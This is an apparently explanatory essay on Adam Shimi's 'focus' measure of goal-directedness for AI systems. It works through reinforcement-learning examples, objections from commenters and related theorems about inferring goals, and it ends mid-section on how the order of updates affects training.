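# How much training makes a policy count as fully goal-directed

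## A measure of how hard a policy is trying, not how well it does

Goal-directedness is the degree to which a system's behaviour aims at a goal, whether or not the system reaches it. Many arguments in AI safety assume that dangerous AI systems will pursue goals, but researchers have no agreed way to tell how far a given system does. In *Focus*, a short 2020 post on the forum LessWrong, Adam Shimi proposed a measure, which he also called focus, based on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every situation. Focus compares the system's behaviour with the policies that a program can learn when it is rewarded for reaching the goal, and measures how near the system comes to the closest of these policies.

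The motivating case is a strong player that loses. AlphaGo, a DeepMind program, beat the Go professional Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016 (Plaat 2026, *Learning to Play*), and it makes sense to describe the program as aiming to win at Go. If it played AlphaZero, a later and stronger DeepMind program, it would lose game after game. Published results support this indirectly. *AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis 2017) reports that an intermediate program of that name won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues 2017) reports that AlphaZero then won 60 games to 40 against a version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days. But AlphaGo is the same program against either opponent, so if it was aiming to win against Lee, it is also aiming to win against AlphaZero.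 It loses because its competence, meaning how well its policy achieves the goal, is too low.

The underlying account of goals is the philosopher Daniel Dennett's. *True Believers* (1981) describes a strategy for predicting behaviour, the intentional stance: treat the object as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe given its situation and what it ought to want, and predict that it will act to further its goals in the light of those beliefs. On Dennett's view, a system whose behaviour this strategy predicts reliably and extensively really does have beliefs and desires, and there is no further fact to look for. The strategy doesn't assume that the system will achieve its goals, since one starts from perfect rationality and revises downward. *Intentional Systems* (1971) gives the example of a chess computer, whose opponent predicts its replies by looking for the best move and lowers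 the estimate of its rationality wherever its play reveals flaws. Shimi accepted the stance and objected only to an extra step that some people take, from "this system has the goal" to "this system will achieve it". He conceded that some minimum of competence may be necessary, since a player can be so bad that one doubts whether it is trying to win.

Dennett's criterion leaves much to the judgement of the person making the predictions. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, went further and argued that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, either from behaviour or from a system's internal states. Focus is an attempt to replace the observer's judgement with a calculation.

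### Policies, rewards and action values

In reinforcement learning, a task consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule that determines the next state from the current state and action, and a reward. Take, for example, a corridor of four states, numbered 1 to 4. In each state the learner can go left or right, which moves it one state over, except that going left from state 1 or right from state 4 leaves it where it is. In Shimi's scheme, a goal is a set of states, and the matching reward is 1 in those states and 0 elsewhere. Here the goal is state 4, so each move that ends there earns 1. A policy without randomness is a choice of left or right in each state, so there are sixteen such policies. Each can be written as four letters, so LRRR goes left in state 1 and right in the other three.

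Later rewards usually count for less than immediate ones. Under a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, a reward on the next move counts in full, the one after that is multiplied by γ, the one after that by γ², and so on. With γ = 0.9, a learner that starts in state 3 and always goes right collects 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, which adds up to 10. The same policy is worth 9 from state 2 and 8.1 from state 1, because the first reward arrives later. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines two such totals, one for a state under a given policy and one for a state together with a first action. A learner starts without these totals, so it estimates either a state value for each state or an action value for each action in each state, and corrects the estimates as rewards come in.

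A greedy learner takes the action with the highest value in each state, so its action values determine its policy. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020) notes that in one standard algorithm, the starting values can be anything. A learner therefore has a policy, which may be any policy, before it has learned anything.

Two algorithms for correcting the values recur in discussions of focus. Write Q(s, a) for the value of action a in state s, r for the reward that follows, s′ for the next state, and α for the learning rate, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how far one experience moves the estimate. Q-learning makes this update:

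Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α × ( r + γ × max Q(s′, ·) − Q(s, a) )

Here max Q(s′, ·) is the highest action value in the next state. SARSA, whose name strings together s, a, r, s′ and a′, uses the value of a′, the action that the learner actually takes next:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α × ( r + γ × Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) )

Suppose α = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, and the learner goes right from state 2 into state 3 and receives no reward. Its current value for that move is 0.2. In state 3, its value for going right is 0.6 and its value for going left is 0.1. Q-learning compares 0.2 with 0 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 and corrects half the difference, so the new value is 0.37. SARSA gives the same result if the learner goes right again. If the learner goes left instead, SARSA compares 0.2 with 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and the value drops to 0.145. *Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains that Q-learning estimates the value of the best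 policy, regardless of which policy the learner is following, while SARSA estimates the value of the policy in use.

### From a goal to a score

The trained set, which Shimi wrote as "Pol", is the set of all policies that a permitted learning process can produce when the goal supplies the reward. It includes policies from the middle of training and from runs with few resources, as well as fully trained ones, so a policy can be incompetent and still count as goal-directed. A half-trained Go program, for example, plays badly, but reward for winning has shaped its play.

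Deciding which learning processes to permit is harder. The broadest option would allow every method, all starting values and any amount of training. Shimi called the resulting set uncomputable and doubted that "all methods" has a definite meaning. Rohin Shah, an AI-safety researcher who commented on the post, pointed out that the set would have to exclude any method that outputs a fixed policy when the goal is G but learns normally for every other goal. Shimi preferred to choose a single algorithm, perhaps SARSA, though he was unsure whether that would exclude policies that ought to count.

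Suppose a Q-learner in the corridor starts with all action values at 0, uses α = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, and breaks ties to the left. Its initial policy is therefore LLLL. In each training sweep, it updates all eight action values once, using the values from before the sweep. The first sweep raises the value of going right in states 3 and 4 to 0.5, because those moves end in the goal, and the policy becomes LLRR. The second sweep carries some of that value back to state 2, where going right is now worth 0.225, and the policy becomes LRRR. The third sweep carries value back to state 1, and the policy becomes RRRR, the best one available. Further sweeps do not change it. Counting from the first sweep onward, the trained set for state 4 is LLRR, LRRR and RRRR.

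The measure also needs a distance between policies. For policies without randomness, Shimi suggested the Hamming distance, which is the number of states in which two policies choose different actions. A system's distance from the trained set is the distance between its policy and the nearest policy in the set. A policy in the set has distance zero and is maximally focused. For example, the policy RLRR differs from LLRR in one state, from RRRR in one and from LRRR in two, so its distance from the set is 1. The table lists this distance and two measures of success for six of the sixteen policies.

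| Policy | Starting states (of 1, 2 and 3) from which it reaches state 4 | Distance from the best policy | Distance from the trained set |
|---|---|---|---|
| RRRR | 1, 2, 3 | 0 | 0 |
| LRRR | 2, 3 | 1 | 0 |
| LLRR | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| RLRR | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| RRRL | 1, 2, 3 | 1 | 1 |
| LLLL | none | 4 | 2 |

LLRR is maximally focused even though it gets stuck in state 1 from two of the three starting states. RRRL reaches the goal from every starting state, then steps out of it and back in forever, and scores worse on focus. A policy's focus can therefore differ from its competence, as Shimi intended. It is less clear that LLRR should count as maximally focused, because only its two right moves come from training. The tie rule supplied its two left moves at the start, and no reward has influenced them yet.

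The last step is to turn the distance into a score. Shimi wrote that focus is "inversely proportional" to the distance but left the exact formula open. It can't be literal inverse proportion, because policies in the trained set have a distance of zero, and the formula would divide by zero. He explained that the distance reflects the proportion of a system's actions that fit with aiming at the goal, which suggests 1 − d/n, where d is the distance and n the number of states. RLRR then scores 0.75 and LLLL 0.5. Another candidate, 1/(1 + d), gives them 0.5 and about 0.33. The two formulas rank policies in the same order within one environment but can rank them differently across environments. A policy with one stray action among a hundred states scores 0.99 on the first formula and 0.5 on the second.

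A system has a separate focus score for each goal, and these scores do not have to add up to a fixed total as probabilities do. Shimi noted that the goal containing all states always gets the maximum score, because every policy is optimal for it. He proposed weighting focus by how demanding the goal is, so that a modest score for a narrow goal could outweigh a perfect score for a trivial one. In a comment, Joe Collman was uneasy about counting a system that only ever fetches bananas as maximally focused on "fetch bananas or win at chess". Shimi replied that enlarging a goal never lowers a system's focus.

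The corridor example contradicts that reply. If the goal is states 1 and 4 together, reward is one move away from every state, and the same learner has the policy LLRR after every sweep. RRRR, which is maximally focused when the goal is state 4 alone, is at distance 2 from the trained set for the larger goal, because from state 2 it moves away from the nearer reward. Changing the tie rule makes no difference, because no ties occur after the first sweep. Even the claim about the goal of all states depends on how one builds the trained set. With reward everywhere, all the action values stay equal, and a learner that breaks ties to the left produces only LLLL. All sixteen policies enter the set only if one allows every way of breaking ties. So Collman's worry is less serious than it looked, at least for a learner with a fixed start, but focus also depends more on the details of the learning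 process than Shimi's informal description suggests.

Shimi presented focus as one component of goal-directedness and said that it is "not the whole story". Focus depends only on a system's actions, so two systems with the same policy get the same score, however much work went into choosing each move. It therefore doesn't measure effort, although "trying hard" can mean that in ordinary speech. Tan Zhi-Xuan, who works on inferring goals from behaviour, distinguished in a comment between how good a planner's search is and how much computation it uses; a poor searcher may search for a long time and still find the answer.

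### What a distance between policies can capture

For policies that give probabilities, Shimi suggested a distance based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence. In a single state, this is the sum over actions of p × ln(p/q), where p and q are the probabilities that the first and second policies give each action. The order of the policies matters. Suppose that in one state a system goes right 999 times in 1,000 and left once, while a trained policy always goes right. The divergence is about 0.001 with the trained policy first, but infinite with the system first, because the trained policy gives going left a probability of zero. Anyone using this version has to choose the order carefully or permit only learners that keep some randomness in their actions.

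Alex Flint doubted that any distance between policies would work. In a comment on Shimi's post, he argued that flipping the sign of one crucial parameter in a neural network could turn highly goal-directed behaviour into chaos. He compared the problem to measuring the similarity of two computer programs from their source code, where a tiny edit can completely change what a program does and a complete rewrite can leave it the same. If policies can be arbitrary programs, deciding whether they behave alike is as hard as the halting problem, which no algorithm solves. Shimi answered that his distance compares behaviour rather than code. He defines a policy as the function from states to actions, so two networks with very different parameters but the same actions are at distance zero, and flipping a sign that wrecks the behaviour produces a large distance. He agreed that a distance between internal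 structures would have the problem Flint described.

The reply deals with the source-code comparison but leaves part of the doubt unanswered. Hamming distance counts differing actions without regard to their consequences, and a single action can decide whether a system ever reaches its goal. Michele Campolo's example, from the same discussion, has a chain of N states. In each state, one action leads to the next state and another leads back to the first. Suppose one learner is trained to reach state k and another to reach state k + 1. Their finished policies differ only in state k, where the first turns back and the second goes on. As N grows, that state becomes a vanishing share of the chain, so each learner has almost perfect focus on the other's goal. But the first learner, starting from state 1, never enters state k + 1. Shimi responded that behaviour alone may not separate the two goals.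 That seems too quick, since the two learners end up going round different loops. Weighting each state by how often the system visits it would put the disagreement at 1/k of the first learner's actions, however long the chain is. But this would ignore what the system would do in states it never enters, which is often good evidence of what it is aiming at.

These problems concern how to measure distance from the trained set, and different tasks may need different measures. Which policies are in the set matters more, because no distance measure can correct for including the wrong ones. Leaving LLLL out of the corridor's trained set was a stipulation, and Shimi saw that some such stipulation is unavoidable, since every policy would be maximally focused if no training were required. He tentatively suggested that the learner might have to update every value at least once, but how much training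 a policy needs to count as maximally focused remains an open question.

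## Why every policy counts as fully goal-directed if no training is required

Shimi found this weak point in his own definition, and the argument behind it has five steps:

1. A learner can start from any policy. With a table of action values, for instance, one can give the policy's chosen action in each state a starting value of 1 and every other action a starting value of 0.
2. The trained set for a goal contains every policy that the learner has at any point in training, whatever its starting point and however long it trains.
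3. No training is one of the possible amounts of training, and a learner that has had none still has its starting policy.
4. So every policy is in the trained set for every goal.
5. A policy in the trained set is at distance zero from it, so every policy is maximally focused on every goal.

The corridor has sixteen policies and sixteen sets of states, counting the empty set and the set of all four. If no training were required, all 256 focus scores, one for each pair of policy and set, would be 1. In Go, a program that resigns on its first move would get the same score for focus on winning as AlphaGo.

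The choice of goal makes no difference because none of the steps uses the reward. The algorithm makes no difference either, as long as an untrained learner keeps its starting policy. The only restriction is that the learner must be able to represent the policy. A small neural network can't encode every possible way of playing Go, so only the policies it can encode would count as fully goal-directed without any training.

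### Where the limit has to go

One response is to reject the first step and fix the starting point. If the corridor learner always starts from LLLL, the trained set for state 4 contains only LLLL, LLRR, LRRR and RRRR, even with no minimum amount of training. The other twelve policies are excluded. But LLLL is still in the trained set for state 4 and for every other goal, although no reward has ever influenced it. It is also hard to justify choosing one starting point over another.

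The problem comes from training runs too short for the reward to have changed anything. Shimi therefore thinks there must be a meaningful lower limit on the resources a learner uses before its policy counts as maximally focused. An upper limit would not help, because longer runs only add policies on which the reward has had more time to act.

The training requirement can also be too high. In a task as small as the corridor, Q-learning with unlimited training reaches an optimal policy from any starting values, provided that it keeps trying every action. If only unlimited training counts, the trained set for state 4 therefore shrinks to RRRR, and distance from the trained set becomes distance from the best policy. AlphaGo drops out of the trained set for winning at Go because it would lose to AlphaZero with both colours. Go has no draws under the usual rules, so a perfect player would always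 win with one of them. AlphaZero almost certainly drops out as well, since it lost some of its games against AlphaGo Zero. Focus would again measure competence, which Shimi had set out to avoid.

In the discussion under Shimi's post, John Wentworth suggested thinking of the trained set as the attractors of reinforcement learning, meaning the policies toward which training pulls a learner. He found this idea more interesting than the definition of focus, and asked what one could prove about such attractors for broad classes of algorithms and goals. Shimi agreed that choosing the minimum and choosing the algorithm both amount to defining the attractors so that they are "neither trivial nor too restrictive". But if "attractor" is taken literally, the trained set for Q-learning in the corridor is restricted to RRRR, because the learner settles only there and passes through half-trained policies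 such as LLRR on the way.

### If the starting point is random

A commenter called Pattern answered the zero-training argument with "yes and no". A random starting policy could in theory be any given policy, but for a non-trivial task it almost certainly won't be, unless somebody has written that policy in by hand. For example, a task with 100 states and two actions in each has 2¹⁰⁰ deterministic policies, about 1.3 × 10³⁰, and a random start has the same tiny chance of being each of them.

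This objection to the argument fails, because a policy belongs to the trained set if training *can* produce it, however rarely. But it suggests a different measure, based on how likely training is to produce a policy. Suppose the corridor learner starts with all action values at 0 and tosses a coin for each state in advance to decide how it will break ties there. All sixteen policies are then equally likely starting points. Suppose also that training stops after 0, 1, 2 or 3 sweeps with equal probability. The table gives the chance of ending with each of six policies, for two goals.

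| Policy | Chance when the goal is state 4 | Chance when the goal is state 1 |
|---|---|---|
| RRRR | 29/64 | 1/64 |
| LRRR | 13/64 | 1/64 |
| LLRR | 5/64 | 5/64 |
| RLRR | 5/64 | 1/64 |
| RRRL | 1/64 | 1/64 |
| LLLL | 1/64 | 29/64 |

This is an improvement. Untrained runs still produce every policy, but they add the same 1/64 to each, so they no longer hide the effect of the reward. LLLL now looks like a policy for state 1 and not for state 4. RLRR and LLRR, which the tie rule separated earlier, now get the same figure for state 4.

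The drawback is that the score depends on competence again. RRRR scores higher than LLRR because longer training runs end there, and how much higher depends on how long the runs are assumed to last. If training is equally likely to stop after any number of sweeps from 0 to 100, RRRR gets about 98 per cent of the probability and LLRR about 0.3 per cent. The goal doesn't determine which assumption is right. Pattern's exception for policies written by hand also matters, because people who build learning systems often choose the starting point deliberately. These objections don't affect the reply's idea of using random behaviour as a baseline, which some later measures adopt.

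### A free choice of algorithm

Requiring a minimum amount of training does not exclude any policy if one may choose the learning algorithm freely. Rohin Shah describes a learner that outputs a fixed policy for one goal only, and one can write such a learner for any policy and any goal. It can meet any training minimum by running the required number of updates, discarding the results and returning the fixed policy. If all such learners are permitted, every policy is still in the trained set for every goal.

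Two obvious restrictions on learners fail to exclude the fixed policy. Requiring good performance on most goals still admits Shah's learner, which performs normally on all goals except one. A learner that outputs the fixed policy for its first million updates and only then begins to learn also satisfies a requirement to eventually find the best policy for every goal. Shimi accepted that keeping some policies out was the main difficulty, and wondered whether reinforcement learning was the right basis for the measure.

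This follows from a general theorem in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017). They studied how to infer what people want from their behavior without knowing how rational they are. They described a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns any reward function into a policy and represents all of the person's skill, biases and mistakes. A pair (p, R) fits an observed policy π if p(R) = π. Their first theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function R, some planner p gives p(R) = π. The proof chooses the planner that returns π whatever the reward. Shah's learner uses the same construction for a single goal.

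Results of this kind usually lose their force once one prefers simple explanations to complicated ones. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that this preference doesn't help here. They measured simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that produces an object, and compared the sensible explanation of a person's behaviour with three absurd ones:

- The person has no preferences (the reward is 0 everywhere), and the planner returns π regardless.
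- The person wants only to do exactly what π does. The reward is 1 for the action that π takes in each state and 0 for any other action, and the planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward.
- The person hates exactly what π does, and the planner picks the action with the lowest immediate reward.

All three absurd planner-reward pairs fit the behaviour perfectly and are short. Running the planner on the reward in any fitting pair produces π, so no fitting pair can be much shorter than the shortest description of π. Each absurd pair consists of π plus a few lines of code, so its length is within a small constant of the minimum. The sensible pair also has a rival that reverses the reward and has the planner reverse it back. This rival produces the same behaviour and is about as long, so we can't use simplicity to distinguish what a person wants from the exact opposite.

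Program length depends on the programming language, and one could invent a language in which the sensible explanation is a single character. The result covers languages that can briefly express the few operations in the construction, as ordinary languages can. Armstrong and Mindermann argued informally that the sensible explanation is longer than the absurd ones, but they left this as a conjecture. A realistic account of a person has to specify the size of each bias, such as how far an irrelevant number shifts what someone will pay for chocolate and why it shifts the price of wine less. People also disagree about which choices are irrational, so an account that settles the matter contains information that the behaviour doesn't. The conjecture seems plausible, but the result is damaging even without it, because a preference for simplicity picks out the sensible explanation only if that explanation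 is clearly simpler than the others.

Armstrong and Mindermann concluded that inferring preferences requires "normative assumptions", beliefs about what counts as roughly rational behaviour that observation alone can't supply. Focus poses an easier problem because the goal is given and only the planner is left open, but a limit on program length fails there too. Any limit high enough to allow Q-learning also allows a shorter program that ignores its reward and always goes left, which puts LLLL in the trained set for every goal. Such a limit excludes complicated fixed policies, such as a long table of Go moves, but not simple ones. Shimi's preference for naming a single algorithm was therefore more than a convenience, because somebody has to decide what counts as learning before looking at the system being judged. That decision is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense.

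### A free choice of goal

Now suppose that the algorithm is fixed and fully trained, but we may attribute any goal to a system. Every policy is then optimal for at least one goal. Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from behaviour, has faced this problem from the start. In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) characterised the set of all reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. That set always includes a reward of zero everywhere, because no policy can then do better than any other. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that no single experiment can show that an agent's reward is not constant, because an agent with a constant reward may behave in any way, including exactly like an agent that wants something.

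Two goals in Shimi's scheme have constant rewards. The goal of all states gives a reward of 1 everywhere, and the empty goal gives 0 everywhere. To deal with the goal of all states, Shimi made each goal's weight inversely proportional to its size. This rule fails for the empty goal, since every policy is optimal for it and its weight would be infinite. Excluding the empty goal would not be enough. Shimi's intuition was that a goal of exactly one state is "not trivial at all", but if no move leads into that state, no policy ever gets the reward and every policy is still optimal.

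Measuring triviality by size can also make a hard goal look trivial. An enormous number of final positions count as a win at Go, but winning against a strong player is still hard. A better measure would be the share of policies that are optimal for the goal, or the share that training on it can produce. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) supports the first option. A reward that makes every action optimal in every state, as the zero reward does, is trivial in a strict sense and ranks all policies equally. The second option is useless unless a minimum amount of training is required, because otherwise the share is 100 per cent for every goal.

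Shah's *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* responds to the argument that a very intelligent system will look like a maximiser of expected utility and must therefore pursue goals. It shows that every policy perfectly maximises some utility function. Let h be the history of the world so far, and define U(h, a) as 1 if the policy would take action a after history h, and as 0 otherwise. The policy earns 1 at every step, and every other policy earns less. Shah's examples are a robot that constantly twitches, an agent that always chooses the action starting with the letter "A", and an agent that follows a randomly generated table of actions. All three maximise such a utility function, but none has a goal in any ordinary sense. No weighting for triviality excludes these utility functions, because each has only one optimal policy, whereas every policy is optimal for a constant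 reward. By the share-of-policies standard, they are therefore as demanding as a goal can be.

*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts that Shah's argument is technically sound but proposes a test based on length of description. A program that describes the twitching robot by a utility function and a maximiser is longer than one that describes only the twitching, so the goal adds nothing. This is consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann's result, because they compared goal-based explanations with one another and found no clear winner, whereas the comment compares a goal-based explanation with one that mentions no goal. The test can give a reason to deny that the robot has a goal, but it doesn't help to choose between possible goals for a system that has one. It also has to restrict which explanations without goals are allowed. A planner and a reward together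 are already a program for the behaviour, so if any program is allowed, the goal-based explanation can at best tie with the shortest.

Shimi's goals are sets of states, which rules out Shah's utilities because they depend on actions, but this restriction excludes few policies. Without the empty goal and the goal of all states, fourteen goals remain in the corridor. With γ = 0.9, fourteen of the sixteen policies are optimal for at least one of them, and only LRLR and RLRL are optimal for none. LLRR, a half-trained policy for state 4, is the only optimal policy for "state 1 or state 4". LRRR is optimal for the goal of states 1, 3 and 4, because it earns a reward on every move from any starting state. Even with unlimited training and a restricted list of goals, we therefore learn almost nothing about a system from knowing that *some* goal fits it perfectly, so a criterion has to be informative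 about a particular goal.

### Nested and overlapping goals

For this reason, Joe Collman suggested the more cautious wording that a system is *consistent with* a certain focus on a goal. He noted that under the current definition any system is maximally focused on many goals at once, and that it is strange to describe it as focusing on each of them. Shimi had no objection to the wording but cared more about the formalism. The weighting by size gives the answer Collman wanted for his banana-fetching system. If the system is equally focused on "bananas" and "bananas or a win at chess", the narrower goal has the greater weight. But the weighting favours the narrower goal even when the broader one is correct. LLRR goes to the nearer of states 1 and 4 from everywhere in the corridor. With ties to the left and a minimum of one sweep, it is maximally focused both on state 4 alone and on "state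 1 or state 4". The weighting therefore favours state 4 alone, which does not explain the policy's two left moves.

Shimi relied on the weighting because he believed that focus never falls when a goal grows. The corridor was one counterexample, and a slightly longer line shows what the claim depends on. Put target B one step to the left of the start and target A three steps to the right, and end each run when the learner reaches either target. With γ = 0.9, going to A from the start is worth 0.9² = 0.81 and going to B is worth 1. A policy that always heads right is optimal for A. It is not optimal for "A or B", because at the start it moves away from the nearer target. The middle of the three states between the targets is two steps from each, so both directions are equally good there. The policy therefore differs from the nearest optimal policy in one state out of three, and its focus drops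 from 1 to about 0.67 when the goal grows.

The drop comes from discounting. With γ = 1, reaching either target is worth 1 however long it takes, and a policy that is optimal for A is also optimal for "A or B". So Shimi's claim holds if a goal means reaching the target eventually, but not if it means reaching it soon. It also holds if no training is required, but only because every score is then at its maximum. In Collman's case, a system that fetches distant bananas and ignores an easy win at chess therefore lacks perfect focus on the combined goal. It can still have perfect focus where the bananas are closer, which is one reason he proposed scoring systems over a family of environments.

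Michele Campolo's chain shows that the problem doesn't depend on the goals' sizes or on one goal containing the other. Its two goals, state k and state k + 1, each contain a single state and neither contains the other, so any weighting by size treats them alike. Shimi called such goals "entangled" and asked which goals an environment entangles. The two learners also differ in a way their near-perfect scores don't reflect. The learner trained to reach k + 1 visits k once every k + 1 moves, almost as often as the learner trained to reach k, which visits it once every k moves but never reaches k + 1. A symmetric distance between the policies can't show that one serves both goals and the other only one.

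### What a criterion has to do

A usable criterion has to exclude some policies for each goal, partly for practical reasons. Grace (2021) set out the argument that AI systems that pursue goals very competently will probably outdo people at attaining them, which is a serious risk if the goals don't match ours. The argument works only if "pursuing a goal" doesn't also describe a creature twitching on the ground. Excluding a few odd policies such as LRLR from every goal is not enough, because we need to know which goals a given system fits and which it doesn't.

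The criterion must also admit weak policies, or it will measure competence rather than goal-directedness. If training starts from LLLL, requiring no sweeps admits an untrained policy, while requiring at least three admits only the best one. A minimum of one or two avoids both problems, but the choice between them determines whether LLRR counts as maximally focused, and the discussion so far gives no reason to prefer either.

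Finally, the verdict should not depend on arbitrary choices, such as how the learner breaks ties. If it breaks them to the left, LLRR is in the trained set for state 4 after one sweep. If it breaks them to the right, it starts with RRRR and keeps it, so LLRR is at distance 2 from the only policy in the set, even though the task and the goal are the same. Armstrong and Mindermann's result suggests that every criterion needs some assumptions. People should therefore be able to defend those assumptions without looking at the system being judged, and small changes to them should rarely alter the verdict. A fixed number of sweeps is a poor training requirement because the number that suits a corridor of four states will not suit one of four hundred. Shimi's suggestion that the learner update every value at least once scales with the task.

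## Requiring every state or action value to be updated at least once

Shimi suggested that the learner update every state value, or every action value, at least once, but gave no argument for this. The rule is attractive because it scales with the task and leaves no value untouched by training. Whether it works depends on how much of a starting value one update removes and on what the learner has already learned before that update.

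### Two states and one sweep

An example world has two states, A and B, and two actions, "stay" and "switch". The goal is B, so the learner earns a reward of 1 for every move that ends in B, including when it stays there. The discount factor is 0.9 and the learning rate is 1, so each update replaces the old action value with the reward plus 0.9 times the highest action value in the next state. The initial action values can be anything.

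Let a be the best starting value in state A and b the best starting value in state B. After one sweep, a move that ends in A is worth 0.9a and a move that ends in B is worth 1 + 0.9b. These figures are the same whichever state the move starts from, so the learner heads for the same place from both states. It always goes to B if 1 + 0.9b is larger. It always goes to A if 0.9a is larger, which happens when a exceeds b by more than about 1.11. If a is 2 and b is 0, for instance, going to A is worth 1.8 and going to B only 1. (Exact ties could bring back other policies, so suppose that the learner breaks them in favour of B.)

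The first sweep also gives both states the same best value, m, because both now offer the same two options. After a second sweep, going to A is worth 0.9m and going to B is worth 1 + 0.9m, so the learner always goes to B, whatever its starting values were. The table shows which of the four deterministic policies are still possible.

| Policy | Action in A | Action in B | No sweep | One sweep | Two sweeps |
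|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always go to B | switch | stay | yes | yes | yes |
| Always go to A | stay | switch | yes | yes | no |
| Always stay | stay | stay | yes | no | no |
| Always switch | switch | switch | yes | no | no |

One sweep removes the inconsistent policies "always stay" and "always switch", which prefer B as a destination from one state and A from the other. But the two policies left in the trained set include "always go to A", which avoids the goal B whenever possible. The same two remain when A is the goal, so with a minimum of one sweep, every system has the same focus on A as on B, and the measure can't distinguish between opposite goals. It also ranks policies badly. Under the formula 1 − d/n, "always go to A" scores 1 for the goal B and "always stay" scores 0.5, although a system that starts in B and always stays there earns the reward on every move.

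Shimi's suggestion also mentions state values, which give a different result. A learner that stores only one value per state must know where each action leads, and it chooses the action with the highest total of reward plus 0.9 times the next state's value. Because it compares destinations even before training, it starts with one of the two consistent policies, and a single sweep leaves only the best one. So in this world, updating every action value once is too weak a requirement, and updating every state value once is so strong that focus becomes a measure of competence.

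### Updates that overwrite only part of a value

Learners usually replace only part of the old value at each update, because a single experience can be misleading when outcomes are partly random. This makes starting values last much longer. The following calculation uses the same kind of sweep as the four-state corridor. *Is Q-Learning Minimax Optimal?* (2021) calls this method synchronous Q-learning. The learning rate is 0.1, the discount factor is 0.9, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and no state ends the task. Total discounted reward therefore can't exceed 10, so it is reasonable to restrict the starting values to between 0 and 10.

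For any deterministic policy, suppose the action it chooses in each state starts with a value of 10 and every other action starts at 0. How far can n sweeps of training close this gap?

1. Suppose that every chosen action is currently worth at least x. An update keeps 0.9 of the old value and adds 0.1 times the sum of the reward and 0.9 times the best value in the next state. The reward is at least 0, and the best value in the next state is at least x, because the chosen action there is worth that much. The new value is therefore at least 0.9x + 0.09x = 0.99x. After n sweeps, every chosen action is worth at least 10 × 0.99ⁿ.
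2. No value ever rises above 10, because the most that an update can aim at is 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10. An action that starts at 0 closes at most a tenth of its distance from 10 in each sweep. After n sweeps, every other action is worth at most 10 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ).
3. The learner still has the original policy if the lower bound for the chosen actions is above the upper bound for the others, which is the case when 0.9ⁿ + 0.99ⁿ is greater than 1.

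For n = 17, the sum is about 1.01, and the chosen actions are worth at least 8.43 while the others are worth at most 8.33. For n = 18, the sum falls to 0.98 and the guarantee no longer holds. Every deterministic policy can therefore persist through at least 17 sweeps in every world that meets the conditions, regardless of the number of states or the goal. If Shimi's minimum were 17 updates of every action value instead of one, it would still exclude none of these policies.

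The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and some policies can last well after every value has been updated. In the two-state world, suppose the value of staying in A starts at 10 and the values of the other three actions start at 0. After 33 sweeps, a learner in B still values switching to A at 6.87 and staying in B at 6.82, so its policy is "always go to A". It begins to stay in B only at the 34th sweep.

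The same reasoning guarantees survival for 179 sweeps at a learning rate of 0.01, and for two sweeps at 0.5, the rate used earlier for the four-state corridor. If the learner may start with any values between 0 and 10, all sixteen corridor policies therefore belong to the trained set for state 4 after one or two sweeps. The earlier result that one or two sweeps exclude the untrained policy depended on starting every value at 0. For a single sweep, the guarantee holds at any learning rate below about 0.91, so requiring one update of every action value has no effect over most of the range of learning rates.

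Both restrictions in the calculation matter. If some states end the task, a chosen action may lead straight into one of them, so its update includes no future value. The lower bound then falls by a tenth per sweep instead of a hundredth, and the guarantee covers six sweeps. If the starting values may exceed 10, no number of sweeps is enough. When the chosen actions start at some larger number C, the policy survives n sweeps if C × 0.9ⁿ is greater than 10 × (1 − 0.99ⁿ), which is true for any n if C is large enough. For example, any deterministic policy can survive 100 sweeps if its chosen actions start at 240,000. Theorems about Q-learning also restrict the starting values. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) assumes the same range, from 0 to 1/(1 − γ), in the theorem discussed below.

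The proof in *Q-Learning* (Watkins and Dayan, 1992) shows how starting values enter the learner's estimates by comparing those estimates to the winnings in an imaginary card game. Each card records one experience's state, action, reward, next state and learning rate. The cards are stacked in order with the newest on top, and the bottom card lists the starting values. To value an action in a state, the player goes down through the deck to the first card that records that action in that state, then tosses a coin that lands heads with a probability equal to the learning rate. On heads, the player collects the reward on the card, moves to its next state and continues with the cards underneath. On tails, the player discards the card and keeps looking. If the player reaches the bottom card, they collect the starting value for the current state and action, and the game ends.

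Watkins and Dayan proved that the learner's estimate equals the average discounted total earned by the best play in this card game. If the deck holds one card for a pair and the learning rate is 0.1, the player goes straight to the bottom card, which holds the starting value, 90 per cent of the time. An action value updated once is therefore 90 per cent starting value. The other 10 per cent combines experience with the value of the next state, which comes from further down the deck. After 17 updates, the player still goes straight to the bottom about 17 per cent of the time.

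### The order of the updates

Setting the starting values to zero removes this problem, since the learner then has no initial preference for the wrong place, but it creates another. Suppose a corridor has five states, with state 5 as the goal, and each run ends when the learner arrives there. All action values start at 0, ties go to the left, the discount factor is 0.9 and each update fully overwrites the old value. This time the learner updates the states one at a time, always using the newest values available.

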